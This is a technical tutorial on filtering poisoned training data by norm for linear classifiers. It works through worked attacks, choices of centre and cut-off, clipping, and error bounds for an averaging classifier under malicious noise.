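# Filtering Corrupted Training Data by Norm: How Much Error a Linear Classifier Keeps

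## Corrupted training data and linear classifiers

A linear classifier sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. Each point x is a list of d numbers, such as the word counts of a review or the pixel values of an image, and the classifier is a list of d weights, written w. It computes the weighted sum w·x and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where w·x equals zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Theorists also call the classifier a halfspace because each class takes up the half of the space on one side of the boundary. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 allows boundaries that don't pass through the origin, because the weight on that coordinate acts as an offset.

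A learning algorithm chooses a classifier w from a training set of n examples, each a point x with a label y of +1 or −1. In the textbook setting, every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, and some true classifier w* labels all of them correctly. Here, an adversary controls a share η of the examples, called the corruption rate, and wants the trained classifier to do badly on fresh data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can feed data to a system that trains on its users' input simply by opening an account. The attacks considered here make the classifier worse overall, rather than targeting one chosen person or image.

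### One distant point

The simplest way to train a linear classifier is to multiply each training point x by its label y, take the mean v of the products, and classify new points by the sign of v·x. Multiplying by the label reflects the negative examples through the origin, so all clean products lie on the same side of the true boundary. If the clean points spread evenly in all directions, v lines up with w*, the normal vector of that boundary. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, build their method on this averaging classifier but note that noisy examples can drag the average far from its true location.

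A single corrupted example can make the averaging classifier mislabel every clean point. Suppose there are a hundred clean points in the plane, twenty-five at each of the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The products y·x add up to (100, 0), so the classifier uses only the first coordinate and gets every point right. If the adversary adds one example at (−300, 0) with the label +1, the sum becomes (−200, 0), v reverses direction, and the classifier gets all hundred clean points wrong. The corruption rate is 1 in 101, just under 1%. The same happens if the added example is anywhere more than 100 from the origin in that direction.

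A single bad point can also defeat a support vector machine, a less crude method than averaging. A support vector machine chooses w to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), summed over the training set, usually with a penalty on large weights. The loss is zero for a point on the correct side with a score of at least 1, and it grows linearly as the score falls below 1. In the example, the true classifier w = (1, 0) has no hinge loss on the clean points and a loss of 301 on the bad one. The weights (−1/300, 0) have no loss on the bad point and slightly more than 1 on each clean point, about 100.3 in all. Without a penalty, this is the minimum, so training produces a classifier that is wrong everywhere. The break-even distance is again 100.

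Both methods fail because a training point's influence grows with its length. An example enters the average as the vector y·x, and a point with positive hinge loss contributes −y·x to the gradient. The natural first response is a norm filter, which limits this influence by discarding every training point farther than a chosen radius R from a chosen centre.

With the centre at the origin and R = 2, the filter keeps all the clean points, whose norm is about 1.41, and removes the corrupted point. An adversary who knows the cut-off has to place points within it. Against the averaging classifier, the best available attack is to put copies at (−1.41, 1.41) with the label +1. Thirty-five copies cause no errors on the clean points, but a thirty-sixth makes the classifier mislabel half of them. The filter therefore raises the share of the training set that an adversary must control from 1% to 26%.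 The example favours the filter because it has only two dimensions, a centre that nobody had to estimate, and clean points that all have the same norm.

### What the adversary may do

Statisticians have studied outliers of this kind since the 1960s, and the basic model of added contamination is named after Peter Huber. In learning theory, Valiant (1985) allowed for errors in the training examples in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how high an error rate any algorithm can tolerate. Security researchers encountered the problem in practice. In *Casting out demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) trained anomaly detectors on network data that already contained attacks, in sets too large to clean by hand, and their term for the remedy, sanitising, remained in use.

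These traditions disagree about what the adversary can touch, and the differences matter for a filter.

In the mildest worst-case model, corruption only adds points. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines Huber's version, in which each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a fixed, unknown error distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues also allow only added points, but their attacker knows the defence and sees the clean data before adding any. They count the added points relative to the clean ones, so "30% poisoned data" in their experiments means a corruption rate η of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

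In the malicious noise model of Valiant and of Kearns and Li, the adversary may replace each example, independently with probability η, with any point and any label. Kearns and Li allow the adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true classifier, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state, but not of future draws. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also defines a stronger version in which the adversary sees the whole sample, and which examples it may replace, before choosing any replacements. In both versions the replaceable examples are chosen at random, so the remaining clean examples are still a fair sample of the clean distribution. Blanc and colleagues therefore treat malicious noise as a kind of addition to the clean data.

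Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n clean examples, chooses a share η of them, and replaces those with whatever it likes. Learning theorists call this nasty noise, although in their definition the number of replacements is binomial rather than fixed at ηn, which makes little difference in large samples. Unlike under malicious noise, the adversary can choose which correct examples to delete. Suppose that 2% of the clean points lie in some unusual region and that η is also 2%. Strong contamination lets the adversary remove every correct example from that region, whereas under malicious noise it can crowd the region with wrong labels but about 98% of the correct examples remain.

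Deleting points threatens the sample mean less than adding them does. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains that one added point can move the mean any distance, whereas removing one point moves it far only if the sample already held an extreme outlier. Deletion can matter more for learning in general. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm must work for every distribution, strong contamination is little worse than malicious noise, adding about η to the error. If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classification problems where efficient algorithms withstand malicious noise at some rate but fail under strong contamination at a thousandth of that rate.

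Blanc and colleagues show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the corruption rate for algorithms whose output does not change when the same point is added once with each label. Averaging meets this condition because the two copies contribute y·x and −y·x, which cancel. A norm filter with a centre and cut-off fixed in advance preserves the property, because it keeps both copies or drops both. A filter whose cut-off is computed from the data (say, "discard the farthest 5%") does not, since the extra pair can shift the cut-off.

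The remaining model changes only the labels. The flips may be random or chosen by an adversary, which is harder to withstand because an adversary can coordinate them. Flipping a label leaves the point's norm unchanged, so a filter that measures distance from one common centre cannot detect the flip, but the damage from each flip is also limited. In the example above, the adversary must flip 26 of the hundred labels before the averaging classifier makes its first mistake. Klivans and colleagues drop outlier removal from their algorithm for this case. Steinhardt and colleagues instead measure each point's distance from the centre of its labelled class. Such a filter catches some flips if the classes are well apart, because a flipped label can put a point far from the centre of its new class.

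A norm filter removes inserted points that lie far from the origin, whether the adversary added them or swapped them in. It cannot restore deleted points or detect inserted points at an ordinary distance. The harm from such inserted points is clearest when all clean points lie on a sphere of radius 1. Klivans and colleagues observe that a learner can then trivially discard any point with a different norm, yet nearly all the difficulty of their problem remains.

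### Error, and two ways of stating it

A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new clean example. A mislabelled example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss on clean data is an upper bound on the error.

Many guarantees also involve the margin γ, the smallest distance from a clean point to the true boundary, which is 1 in the example. Doubling every coordinate doubles the margin, so it is meaningful only relative to the points' norms.

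Some papers fix η and bound the error. Others fix a target error, usually written ε, and bound the noise tolerance, which is the highest corruption rate at which the method still reaches the target. The two forms are equivalent, and solving for ε converts the second into the first. If a method reaches every target ε as long as η is at most cε², for some constant c, then the smallest error it guarantees at a given η is √(η/c). "Tolerates η of order ε²" therefore means "has error of order √η". The conversion assumes that the user can choose ε to suit η, which requires knowing at least an upper bound on η.

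The best-known limit in the field can be stated in terms of either noise or error. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) cites Kearns and Li's result that a learner with target error ε can tolerate a malicious noise rate of at most ε/(1 + ε). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the same result as a minimum error of η/(1 − η) at noise rate η, for learners that output a deterministic rule. Setting η = ε/(1 + ε) and solving for ε converts the first form into the second. Any upper limit on the tolerable noise rate can be converted into a lower limit on error in this way. Long and Servedio, in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved that no method that minimises a convex stand-in for the error, such as the hinge loss, can tolerate a noise rate of more than order εγ on all data with margin γ. Equivalently,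 every such method has error of order η/γ on some dataset.

| Result under malicious noise | Tolerance | Error | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any deterministic rule, arbitrary data (Kearns and Li) | ε/(1 + ε) | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% |
| Plain averaging, points uniform on a sphere (reported by Klivans and colleagues) | ε/√d | η√d | 10% if d = 100 |
| Direction filter, then averaging, same data (Klivans and colleagues) | ε², up to a logarithm | √η, up to a logarithm | 10% |
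| Direction filter with boosting, Gaussian-like data (Klivans and colleagues) | ε³, up to logarithms | cube root of η, up to logarithms | 22% |
| Limit for convex losses with margin γ (Long and Servedio) | εγ | η/γ | 10% if γ = 0.1 |

Except in the top row, the percentages are calculated with all constants and logarithms set to 1, so they show how the bounds scale but don't predict results on a real dataset. The omitted factors are not small, since including just the logarithm in the third row, with d = 100, raises 10% to about 25%. In the second row, the bound for plain averaging grows with dimension and reaches 100% at d = 10,000, so it guarantees nothing there.

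Shen's own theorem does not fit the table because the corruption rate it tolerates does not depend on the target error ε. It assumes both a margin and well-behaved clusters of data, and tolerates a corruption rate η of up to 2⁻³² (about one example in four billion). The target error instead determines the required margin γ, which is at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d in dimension d. For any η within the tolerance, the smallest error the theorem guarantees is therefore 2·exp(−γ√d/16), which depends only on the margin and dimension.

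### Where the remaining error comes from

After filtering, the trained classifier can still have error for three reasons. Corrupted points with norms within the cut-off remain in the training data and influence w. The filter also discards clean points, and the ones it keeps may no longer represent the clean distribution. Finally, even n clean examples give only an estimate of the clean distribution.

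Steinhardt and colleagues separate the same effects when they bound the damage an attacker can do to a filtered support vector machine. To handle the bad points that survive the filter, they use the fact that the hinge loss is never negative, so the loss on clean and bad points together is at least the loss on the clean points alone. This bound always holds, but it is loose when the final classifier fits the bad points poorly.

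As an approximation, they analyse a defender who trains on all the clean data, including points the filter would remove, and argue that this makes little difference if the filter is not too aggressive. Yet they mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data as an example. When the removed share p is that large, the assumption needs checking on each dataset, because the points farthest from the centre may determine where the boundary lies.

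A finite sample causes error even when η is zero. For Gaussian data in d dimensions with unit variance in every direction, the average of n clean points differs from the true mean by a distance of order √(d/n), which is about 0.1 for ten thousand points in a hundred dimensions.

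## Choosing the centre, the cut-off and the share of points to remove

Setting up a norm filter takes five steps:

1. Put the features on comparable scales.
2. Choose a centre, or one centre for each class.
3. Compute each training point's distance from the centre, or from the centre of its labelled class.
4. Set the cut-off radius R, either directly or by choosing the share p of points to remove.
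5. Discard every point farther away than R and train on the rest.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) take the mean of each class as its centre and set a separate cut-off for each class so that the filter discards the farthest 5% of points. They then train a support vector machine on the rest.

Filtering before fitting also has support in linear regression. In *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) clean the features and then apply a standard estimator, although their filter is more elaborate than a distance check. They quote Peter Huber's view that gross outliers in the features are a typical cause of breakdown in regression.

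### Scaling the features

A squared distance is a sum of squared differences over all features, so one feature in large units can dominate it. With income in dollars and age in years, the filter would discard the people with the highest incomes, whatever their age. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation fixes this. It doesn't restrict the classifier, because multiplying the feature's weight by the same number leaves w·x unchanged. Correlated features also need a linear transformation, which Pensia and colleagues note can turn any known covariance matrix into the identity, giving the data variance 1 in every direction. The constant coordinate that carries the offset should stay out of both the scaling and the distances.

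The defender usually has to estimate the standard deviations from corrupted data. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 over a thousand clean points, a single bad value of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 32. Dividing by 32 then makes other bad values look ordinary, even those 30 clean standard deviations out. The interquartile range, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles, is much harder to inflate. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that, for Gaussian data with η below 1/8, it recovers the standard deviation with a relative error of order η plus sampling error. But it is useless for sparse features, because a word missing from more than three quarters of the documents has an interquartile range of zero.

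Even without an adversary, rare features make the filter discard mostly documents with unusual vocabulary. A word that appears in one document in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so after scaling, a document containing it lies about 32 units from the mean on that axis. With 1,000 scaled features, the average squared distance from the mean is 1,000, and one such word adds about 1,000 more. Merging or dropping very rare features before scaling avoids the problem.

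### The centre

If the centre is off by δ, each distance changes by at most δ, by the triangle inequality. The centre's error therefore only has to be small compared with R, which is a much weaker requirement than estimating the mean accurately.

The origin does not have to be estimated, and an adversary cannot move it. It works well as the centre when the data are already spread around zero. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, however, distance from the origin mostly measures how much ink an image contains, so the filter discards heavily inked digits.

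A ball around the origin also admits points in every direction with either label, so a bad point that survives the filter can push the weights away from the true classifier as hard as any clean point pushes them toward it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) proves a strong form of this weakness for logistic regression that updates after each example. If the attacker can insert points anywhere in the stream, the number of points needed to bring the weights within ε of any chosen target grows only as log(1/ε).

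Centring the filter on each class can rule out some of these attacks. Let μ₊ be the centre of the positive class, and suppose that the radius R is smaller than ‖μ₊‖. Every retained positive example x then satisfies μ₊·x ≥ ‖μ₊‖(‖μ₊‖ − R) > 0, so none of them can point away from the class centre. In high dimensions, however, a radius this small would usually remove most of the class. Take two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres at μ and −μ, where ‖μ‖ = 3. The classes are well separated, since the best classifier has an error rate of only 0.13%, but a typical point lies about 10 from its own class centre and 10.4 from the origin. The origin is only 3 from each class centre, so any ball around a centre that keeps most of the class also contains the origin, and centring the filter on each class helps the defender little.

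Wang and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Class centres gave more protection than the origin on three datasets (tumour measurements, digits and images of clothing) but not on film reviews.

The obvious estimate of a class centre is the mean of the training points with that label. The defender computes this mean before discarding any points, so the adversary can use one distant point to shift it and help other corrupted points pass the filter, even if the distant point is then discarded. Koh and colleagues argue that a single distant point cannot move the mean arbitrarily far because the filter would discard it, but this ignores the order of the two steps.

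Suppose that a class has 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, of which 980 are clean and follow a standard Gaussian around zero, and that the filter removes the 50 points farthest from the class mean. The adversary places one bad point at a distance of 1,000,000 from zero and the other nineteen at 1,500 in the same direction. This moves the mean to about 1,030 from zero, so the clean points are about 1,030 from the mean, while the nineteen are only about 470 from it. The filter removes the point at 1,000,000 and 49 clean points, and keeps the other nineteen bad points.

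A second pass fixes the problem in this example. The mean of the retained points is only about 30 from the true centre, and if the defender measures all 1,000 points again from that mean, the twenty bad ones are the farthest. Features with a limited range, such as pixel values, also make the sacrifice much less effective. A plain class mean is still a risky centre. Steinhardt and colleagues misled a filter by poisoning the class means it relied on.

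If the defender has a small set of verified examples, the adversary cannot shift their mean. Wang and colleagues assume such a set when they compute class centres. The set need not be large. With a variance of 1 in every direction, the mean of 100 verified points in 100 dimensions is about 1 away from the true mean, while individual points are typically about 10 away. The greater danger is that the verified set lacks some legitimate group of examples, which the filter may then treat as outliers.

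Without verified data, a median is the natural choice of centre. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. When η is 2% and the clean data are standard Gaussian, corruption can move each coordinate of this median by at most about 0.05, so in 100 dimensions it can move the whole centre by at most about 0.5, apart from sampling error. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* rejects this median as a final estimate of the mean because its error can grow as η√d. That error is tolerable for a filter whose radius also grows as √d. On sparse text, the coordinate-wise median is zero for nearly every word, so using it amounts to using the origin.

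The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point pulls on it with equal strength, regardless of distance. If the data are standard Gaussian in many dimensions and a candidate centre is off by δ, the clean points pull it back with an average strength of about δ/√d. The bad points can balance this pull up to a displacement of about √d·η/(1 − η), or 0.2 in the example. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes, but computing it takes an iterative procedure.

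The defender can usually detect a bad centre from the discarded points, which may come almost entirely from one class or lie on one side of the retained data. The defender can also recompute the centre from the retained points, and a large shift suggests that the original centre was wrong.

### A cut-off from assumptions about the clean data

If the clean points follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The distance is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. The probability that a clean point's distance exceeds √d + t is at most exp(−t²/2), so a cut-off of R = √d + √(2 ln(n/δ)) keeps all n clean points with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and δ = 1%, R is 14.8.

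Real data often have heavier tails. Suppose the defender knows only that the variance of the clean data is at most σ² in every direction. The mean squared distance of a clean point from the true centre is then at most dσ². By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds some level is at most its mean divided by that level. A cut-off of R = 2σ√(d/η) corresponds to a squared distance of 4σ²d/η, so a clean point falls outside it with probability at most dσ²/(4σ²d/η) = η/4. The number of clean points the filter discards is therefore, on average, at most a quarter of the maximum number of bad points.

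Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use the same radius R around the mean of the clean sample. They cite a theorem that, for large enough samples, the points inside this ball make up at least a share 1 − η of the clean data and are stable, with high probability. Stable here means that deleting any share η of the points moves their mean by at most a constant times σ√η and changes their variance in any direction by at most a constant times σ². When η is small, the mean barely moves, but the variance may still change considerably. The ball is used for the proof, since nobody can compute the mean of the clean sample from corrupted data. A defender whose centre is off by δ has to enlarge R by δ to be sure of keeping all the points in this ball.

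The weaker assumption makes the filter far more permissive. With 100 dimensions, σ = 1 and η = 2%, the cut-off is 141, nearly ten times the Gaussian cut-off. No smaller radius would give the same guarantee, because a clean distribution can have a share η/4 of its points at exactly that distance and the rest at the centre, and still satisfy the variance limit.

When the features have different variances, the sum of the variances can replace dσ² in the calculation. This gives a smaller radius than using the largest variance for all d directions. If the defender has scaled each feature to variance 1, the sum is d, regardless of how the features are correlated.

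Both formulas require information about the clean data that may be impossible to estimate from the corrupted sample. Assuming too small a σ is easy to notice, because the filter discards many clean points. Assuming too large a σ is harder to notice, because the filter discards almost nothing, just as it would if the data contained no outliers.

### A cut-off from a quantile

Alternatively, the defender can remove the share p of points farthest from the centre and let the data determine R. This requires only an upper bound on η, not knowledge of the clean distribution's scale or shape.

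Suppose that ηn of the n training points are bad and that p is greater than η. At most ηn of the pn removed points are bad, so at least (p − η)n are clean. Each of those lies at least as far from the centre as any retained point. Since there are (1 − η)n clean points, every retained point, clean or bad, lies within the upper quantile of the clean points' distances at level (p − η)/(1 − η), which is the distance that this share of the clean points reach or exceed.

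No such bound holds when p is smaller than η. The adversary can put all ηn bad points farther from the centre than any clean point, at any distance. The filter removes only pn of them, so (η − p)n survive. When p equals η, a bad point can survive only if the filter has removed a clean point in its place, so no retained point lies farther from the centre than the farthest clean point.

If a filter removes the 50 farthest points from a set of 1,000, of which 20 are bad, then at least 30 of the removed points are clean, or 3.1% of the 980 clean points. Every remaining bad point is therefore no farther from the centre than the 30th farthest clean point. For standard Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, that distance is about 11.3. If all 20 bad points are close to the centre, the filter removes 50 clean points instead, or 5.1%, and the cut-off R falls to about 11.1. The adversary can therefore change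 the cut-off by only about 0.2. If the defender removed only 15 points, five bad points could remain at any distance.

The argument counts the clean points present in the training set. Under strong contamination, the adversary may also have deleted 20 clean points from an original thousand, in which case the same 30 clean points removed by the filter make up 3% of the original clean sample. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives a version for the underlying distribution. If an adversary corrupts a share η of a sample under strong contamination, the sample quantile of level q lies between the true quantiles of levels q − η and q + η, apart from a sampling error of order 1/√n. For distances from a fixed centre, setting q = 1 − p again gives the level p − η: the cut-off is at most the distance exceeded by a share p − η of the clean distribution, apart from the same sampling error.

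The quantile bound holds for any centre, including one that the adversary has moved, but it is less useful the further that centre is from the true one. In the earlier example with a sacrificed point, the nineteen survivors were closer to the false centre than the clean points were, but they were 1,500 away from the true centre.

Removing a fixed share from each class needs more care than removing it from the whole dataset, because the adversary can give all its points the same label. Koh and colleagues add up to 3% bad points and remove 5% of each class. One of their datasets, the Enron spam corpus, has 4,137 training emails, of which about 30% are spam according to Steinhardt and colleagues. If the adversary adds 3%, or 124 emails, and labels them all as spam, they make up 9% of that class. Removing 5% of the class then leaves at least 56 of them, at any distance from the centre the adversary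 chooses.

To be safe, the share of points removed from a class must exceed the largest share of that class that could be bad. The defender can also measure each point's distance from its own class centre but rank all the distances together. Then p > η is again enough, but the more widely spread class loses more of its clean points.

When η is uncertain, it is usually better to remove too many points than too few, because an underestimate can leave corrupted points at any distance from the centre, while an overestimate removes some clean data. Wang and colleagues tested cut-offs that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean examples, with attackers supplying a tenth of the stream. Error was mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90%. Their learner uses each example only once, and smaller cut-offs slowed its learning, so the best share may differ for a classifier trained on the whole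 dataset at once.

Sorting the retained points by distance helps to detect when too few points were removed. In the Gaussian example, the median distance is about 10 and the largest retained distance is at most 11.3. If the largest were 50, either the clean data would have heavy tails or some distant bad points would remain, and the defender should inspect the most distant points before training.

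### The cost of discarding clean points

Discarding clean points can shift the mean of those that remain. Suppose the filter discards a share q of the clean data. Along any direction, let a be the average position of the retained points and b that of the discarded ones, both measured from the clean mean. The overall average is zero, so (1 − q)a + qb = 0, and b = −a(1 − q)/q. The variance along this direction is at least (1 − q)a² + qb², which simplifies to a²(1 − q)/q. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, then |a| is always at most σ√(q/(1 − q)), so the mean moves by at most that distance.

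The bound is exact. Goroncy and Rychlik describe a sample of n values in which one lies √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean and the others are equal. Removing that value, a share q = 1/n of the sample, raises the mean by σ/√(n − 1), which equals the bound σ√(q/(1 − q)).

Lighter tails reduce the shift because the outermost points are not so far out. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, show that it is at most of order σq^(1 − 1/k) if σ bounds the k-th moments in every direction. With k = 2 this is the √q of the variance bound, and larger values of k bring it closer to q itself. For a Gaussian, the worst case is to cut off one whole tail:

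| Share of clean points discarded | Largest shift, variance at most σ² | Largest shift, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10σ | 0.03σ |
| 5% | 0.23σ | 0.11σ |
| 30% | 0.65σ | 0.50σ |

These figures assume the worst possible choice of discarded points, and a norm filter with a good centre does much better. If the clean data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the filter uses their true centre, the retained data are still symmetric around that centre, so the mean does not move. If the centre is off by 0.5 in 100 dimensions with unit variance, discarding 5% of the points shifts the mean by about 0.01.

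Filtering doesn't change the direction of the averaging classifier either, provided that the true centre is the origin and the true boundary passes through it. Flipping the sign of every point's component along any direction u perpendicular to w* leaves each point's norm and label unchanged, and maps the retained distribution onto itself. The average of y·x therefore has no component along u and still points along w*. Discarding the farthest 5% in 100 dimensions shortens this average by less than 1%, which does not affect the sign of any prediction.

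Real data rarely have this symmetry, and the mean does not capture every loss. Suppose that 3% of legitimate emails are in a second language and lie far from the centre because their vocabulary is different. A filter that removes 5% may discard them all. The mean of the remaining emails might hardly change, but the classifier would have no examples in that language to learn from and might mislabel all 3%. An adversary could also try to cause such losses deliberately. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not include this, which favours the defender.

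### Clipping and rescaling to unit length

The defender can clip a distant point instead of discarding it, moving it straight towards the centre until its distance is R. Clipping keeps every example in the training set, so a distant but legitimate group still has some influence. If the filter uses the true mean as its centre and a share q of clean points lies beyond R, clipping moves the clean mean by at most σ√q. At q = 5% this bound is 0.22σ, almost the same as the 0.23σ bound for discarding.

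Discarding and clipping differ more in how they treat bad points. Discarding removes a careless adversary's most distant points, while clipping moves them to distance R and keeps them all in the training set. An adversary who knows R would place its points at that distance anyway, so against that adversary clipping is little worse than discarding.

Clipping towards the origin multiplies x by a positive number, so it cannot change the sign of w·x. With any other centre, or with a boundary that does not pass through the origin, a clipped point can cross the true boundary while keeping its old label, an error that discarding never creates. For example, if the boundary lies at 5 on the first axis, clipping a positive example from (6, 0) to (4, 0) makes its label wrong.

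Rescaling every point to unit length gives all examples the same norm, so there is no radius to choose. When the boundary passes through the origin, the true classifier still labels every clean example correctly, and rescaling a new point doesn't change the trained classifier's answer. For boundaries with an offset b, the defender should append the constant coordinate first and then rescale the longer vector. Appending it after rescaling would change the problem, because w·x/‖x‖ + b can have a different sign from w·x + b.

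In the opening example of a hundred clean points at the corners of a square, with a filter at R = 2, the adversary needed 36 bad points to make the averaging classifier err. With unit-length points, the adversary needs 51, because a bad point can no longer be longer than a clean one. The share of the training set that the adversary must control rises from 26% to 34%.

Rescaling also removes the differences in length that a norm filter uses. The bad point at (−300, 0) becomes (−1, 0), which is as long as every clean point. A defender who wants to do both should therefore filter first and then rescale.

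## How a limit on norms limits the error of an averaging classifier

A norm filter limits how far corrupted points can turn the averaging classifier, and for Gaussian data the largest possible error has an exact formula.

The averaging classifier sets its weights v to the mean of the products y·x. It comes from Servedio's *On PAC Learning Using Winnow, Perceptron, and a Perceptron-Like Algorithm*, which analyses it for points spread uniformly over a sphere. The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, also adds up products y·x, but only for examples that its current weights misclassify. In Servedio's simulations with randomly flipped labels, the Perceptron's error fell and then rose again, while the averaging classifier's error kept falling. Servedio suggests that once the Perceptron is fairly accurate, most of its updates come from examples with wrong labels.

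Random label flips do little harm to averaging. If each label flips with probability β < 1/2, the expected average is multiplied by 1 − 2β but keeps its direction. An adversary who chooses the points as well as the labels can change that direction.

### The proof for Gaussian data

Suppose the clean points follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the true boundary passes through the origin, and w* has length 1. The filter keeps points within distance R of the origin, where R is large enough to retain nearly all the clean points. A share η of the retained points are bad. We also assume the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error, which would add to the error derived below.

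The clean products average to √(2/π) w*. Along w*, each product has the component y(w*·x) = |w*·x|. Since w*·x is a standard Gaussian, its mean absolute value is twice the integral of z·exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) from zero to infinity, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Along any direction u perpendicular to w*, the average of y(u·x) is zero, because u·x has mean zero and is independent of w*·x, and therefore of the label.

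Each retained bad point has norm at most R, and so does its product y·x. The average b of the bad products is then no longer than R either, and the classifier's weights are

v = 0.80(1 − η) w* + ηb.

Picture the clean part as an arrow of length 0.80(1 − η) along w*. The bad points move its tip by at most ηR, so the tip of v lies in a ball of radius ηR around the tip of the clean arrow. As long as the ball does not reach the origin, the direction in it farthest from w* runs along a line that starts at the origin and just touches the ball. That line meets the ball's radius at a right angle, so the angle θ between v and w* satisfies

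sin θ ≤ ηR / (0.80(1 − η)).

The two classifiers' labels for a new point x depend only on its projection onto the plane of w* and v. For Gaussian data, this projection is equally likely to point in any direction. The classifiers disagree when it falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with angle θ, so the error is 2θ/(2π) = θ/π.

With d = 100, η = 1% and R = 12, the bad points can move the average by 0.12, and the clean arrow has length 0.79. The sine of θ is therefore at most 0.152, which makes θ at most 0.1525 radians (8.7 degrees) and the error at most 4.9%. The cut-off at R = 12 discards about 0.3% of the clean points, too few to affect the result.

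The bound is tight, because an adversary who knows w* and R can reach it by putting every bad point at the same place on the cut-off sphere, 98.7 degrees from w*, with the label +1. Lowering the cut-off hardly helps, because bad points at norm 10, typical of the clean points, still cause an error of 4.0%. A much lower cut-off would discard most of the clean data.

The same formula applies to a filter that removes a fixed share of points. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, 20 of them bad, a filter that removes the farthest 50 may keep all 20 bad points. These then make up 2.1% of the retained points and lie at distances of up to about 11.1, so the worst error is just under 10%.

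If the filter's centre is a distance δ from the origin, a retained point can have norm as large as R + δ, so R + δ replaces R in the formula. An offset of 0.5 raises the 4.9% to 5.1%. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) compares all pairs of points, so its pruning step needs no centre. The step discards any point that is far from more than a fraction 2η of the others. On Gaussian data, with high probability, it removes no clean points, and every remaining point is within order √d of the true mean, up to a logarithmic factor.

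### Why the tolerance falls as 1/√d

For Gaussian data with d features, the cut-off is close to √d, so the worst error is about 0.4·η√d when the corruption rate η is small. At a fixed corruption rate, four times as many features would double this error. The noise tolerance, which is the highest corruption rate that keeps the error within a target ε, is about 2.5·ε/√d.

The bound fails once ηR reaches 0.80(1 − η), because the bad points can then cancel the clean average. This happens at η = 0.80/(R + 0.80), which is 6.2% for R = 12 and approaches 0.80/√d in high dimensions.

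In 10,000 dimensions with R = 103, a corruption rate of about 0.8% is enough to reverse the classifier. At 1%, the clean points contribute a vector of length 0.79, and the bad points can contribute 1.03 in the opposite direction. The weights become −0.24 w*, and the classifier mislabels every clean point. Bad points with norm 100, which is typical of clean points, still contribute 1.00, so no norm filter that keeps most of the clean data can prevent this attack.

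This happens because clean and bad points add up differently. A clean point has length √d, but its component along w* averages only 0.80. The rest points in a random perpendicular direction and cancels against other clean points. Bad points can all lie in one direction, so their full lengths add up. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018) distinguishes between corrupted data that distort a mean through extreme magnitudes and through extreme directions, and a norm filter deals only with the magnitudes. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) prunes by norm and then filters by direction, which estimates the mean of Gaussian-like data with an error of order η√log(1/η) in any dimension.

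*Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) credits averaging to Servedio and proves that it tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/√d. The clean points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so all lengths are smaller by a factor of √d. The clean average has length of order 1/√d, and the average of the bad points has length at most 1. The factor of √d in the noise rate remains even though a norm filter removes every point off the sphere.

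Their version averages only the positive examples. This roughly doubles the adversary's influence, because all the bad points can be labeled positive, while only half of the clean ones are. In the 100-dimensional example, the worst error would rise from 4.9% to 9.8%. Averaging y·x over both classes avoids this increase.

Kalai and colleagues also raise the tolerance to about ε/d^(1/4) by discarding examples that lie too close to another example. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so clean points are almost √2 apart. Bad points stacked in one place are much closer together.

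Suppose that M bad points survive and that no two of them have an inner product above s. The squared length of their average is a sum of M terms equal to 1 and M(M − 1) terms of at most s, divided by M², so it is at most 1/M + s. Clean pairs have inner products of order 1/√d, up to a logarithm, so the defender can set s at that level. The average of many bad points then has length of order d^(−1/4) instead of 1. With 100,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, a limit of s = 0.07 spares practically every clean pair and raises the share of bad points needed to cancel the clean average from about 0.8% to about 2.9%.

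### Heavy tails

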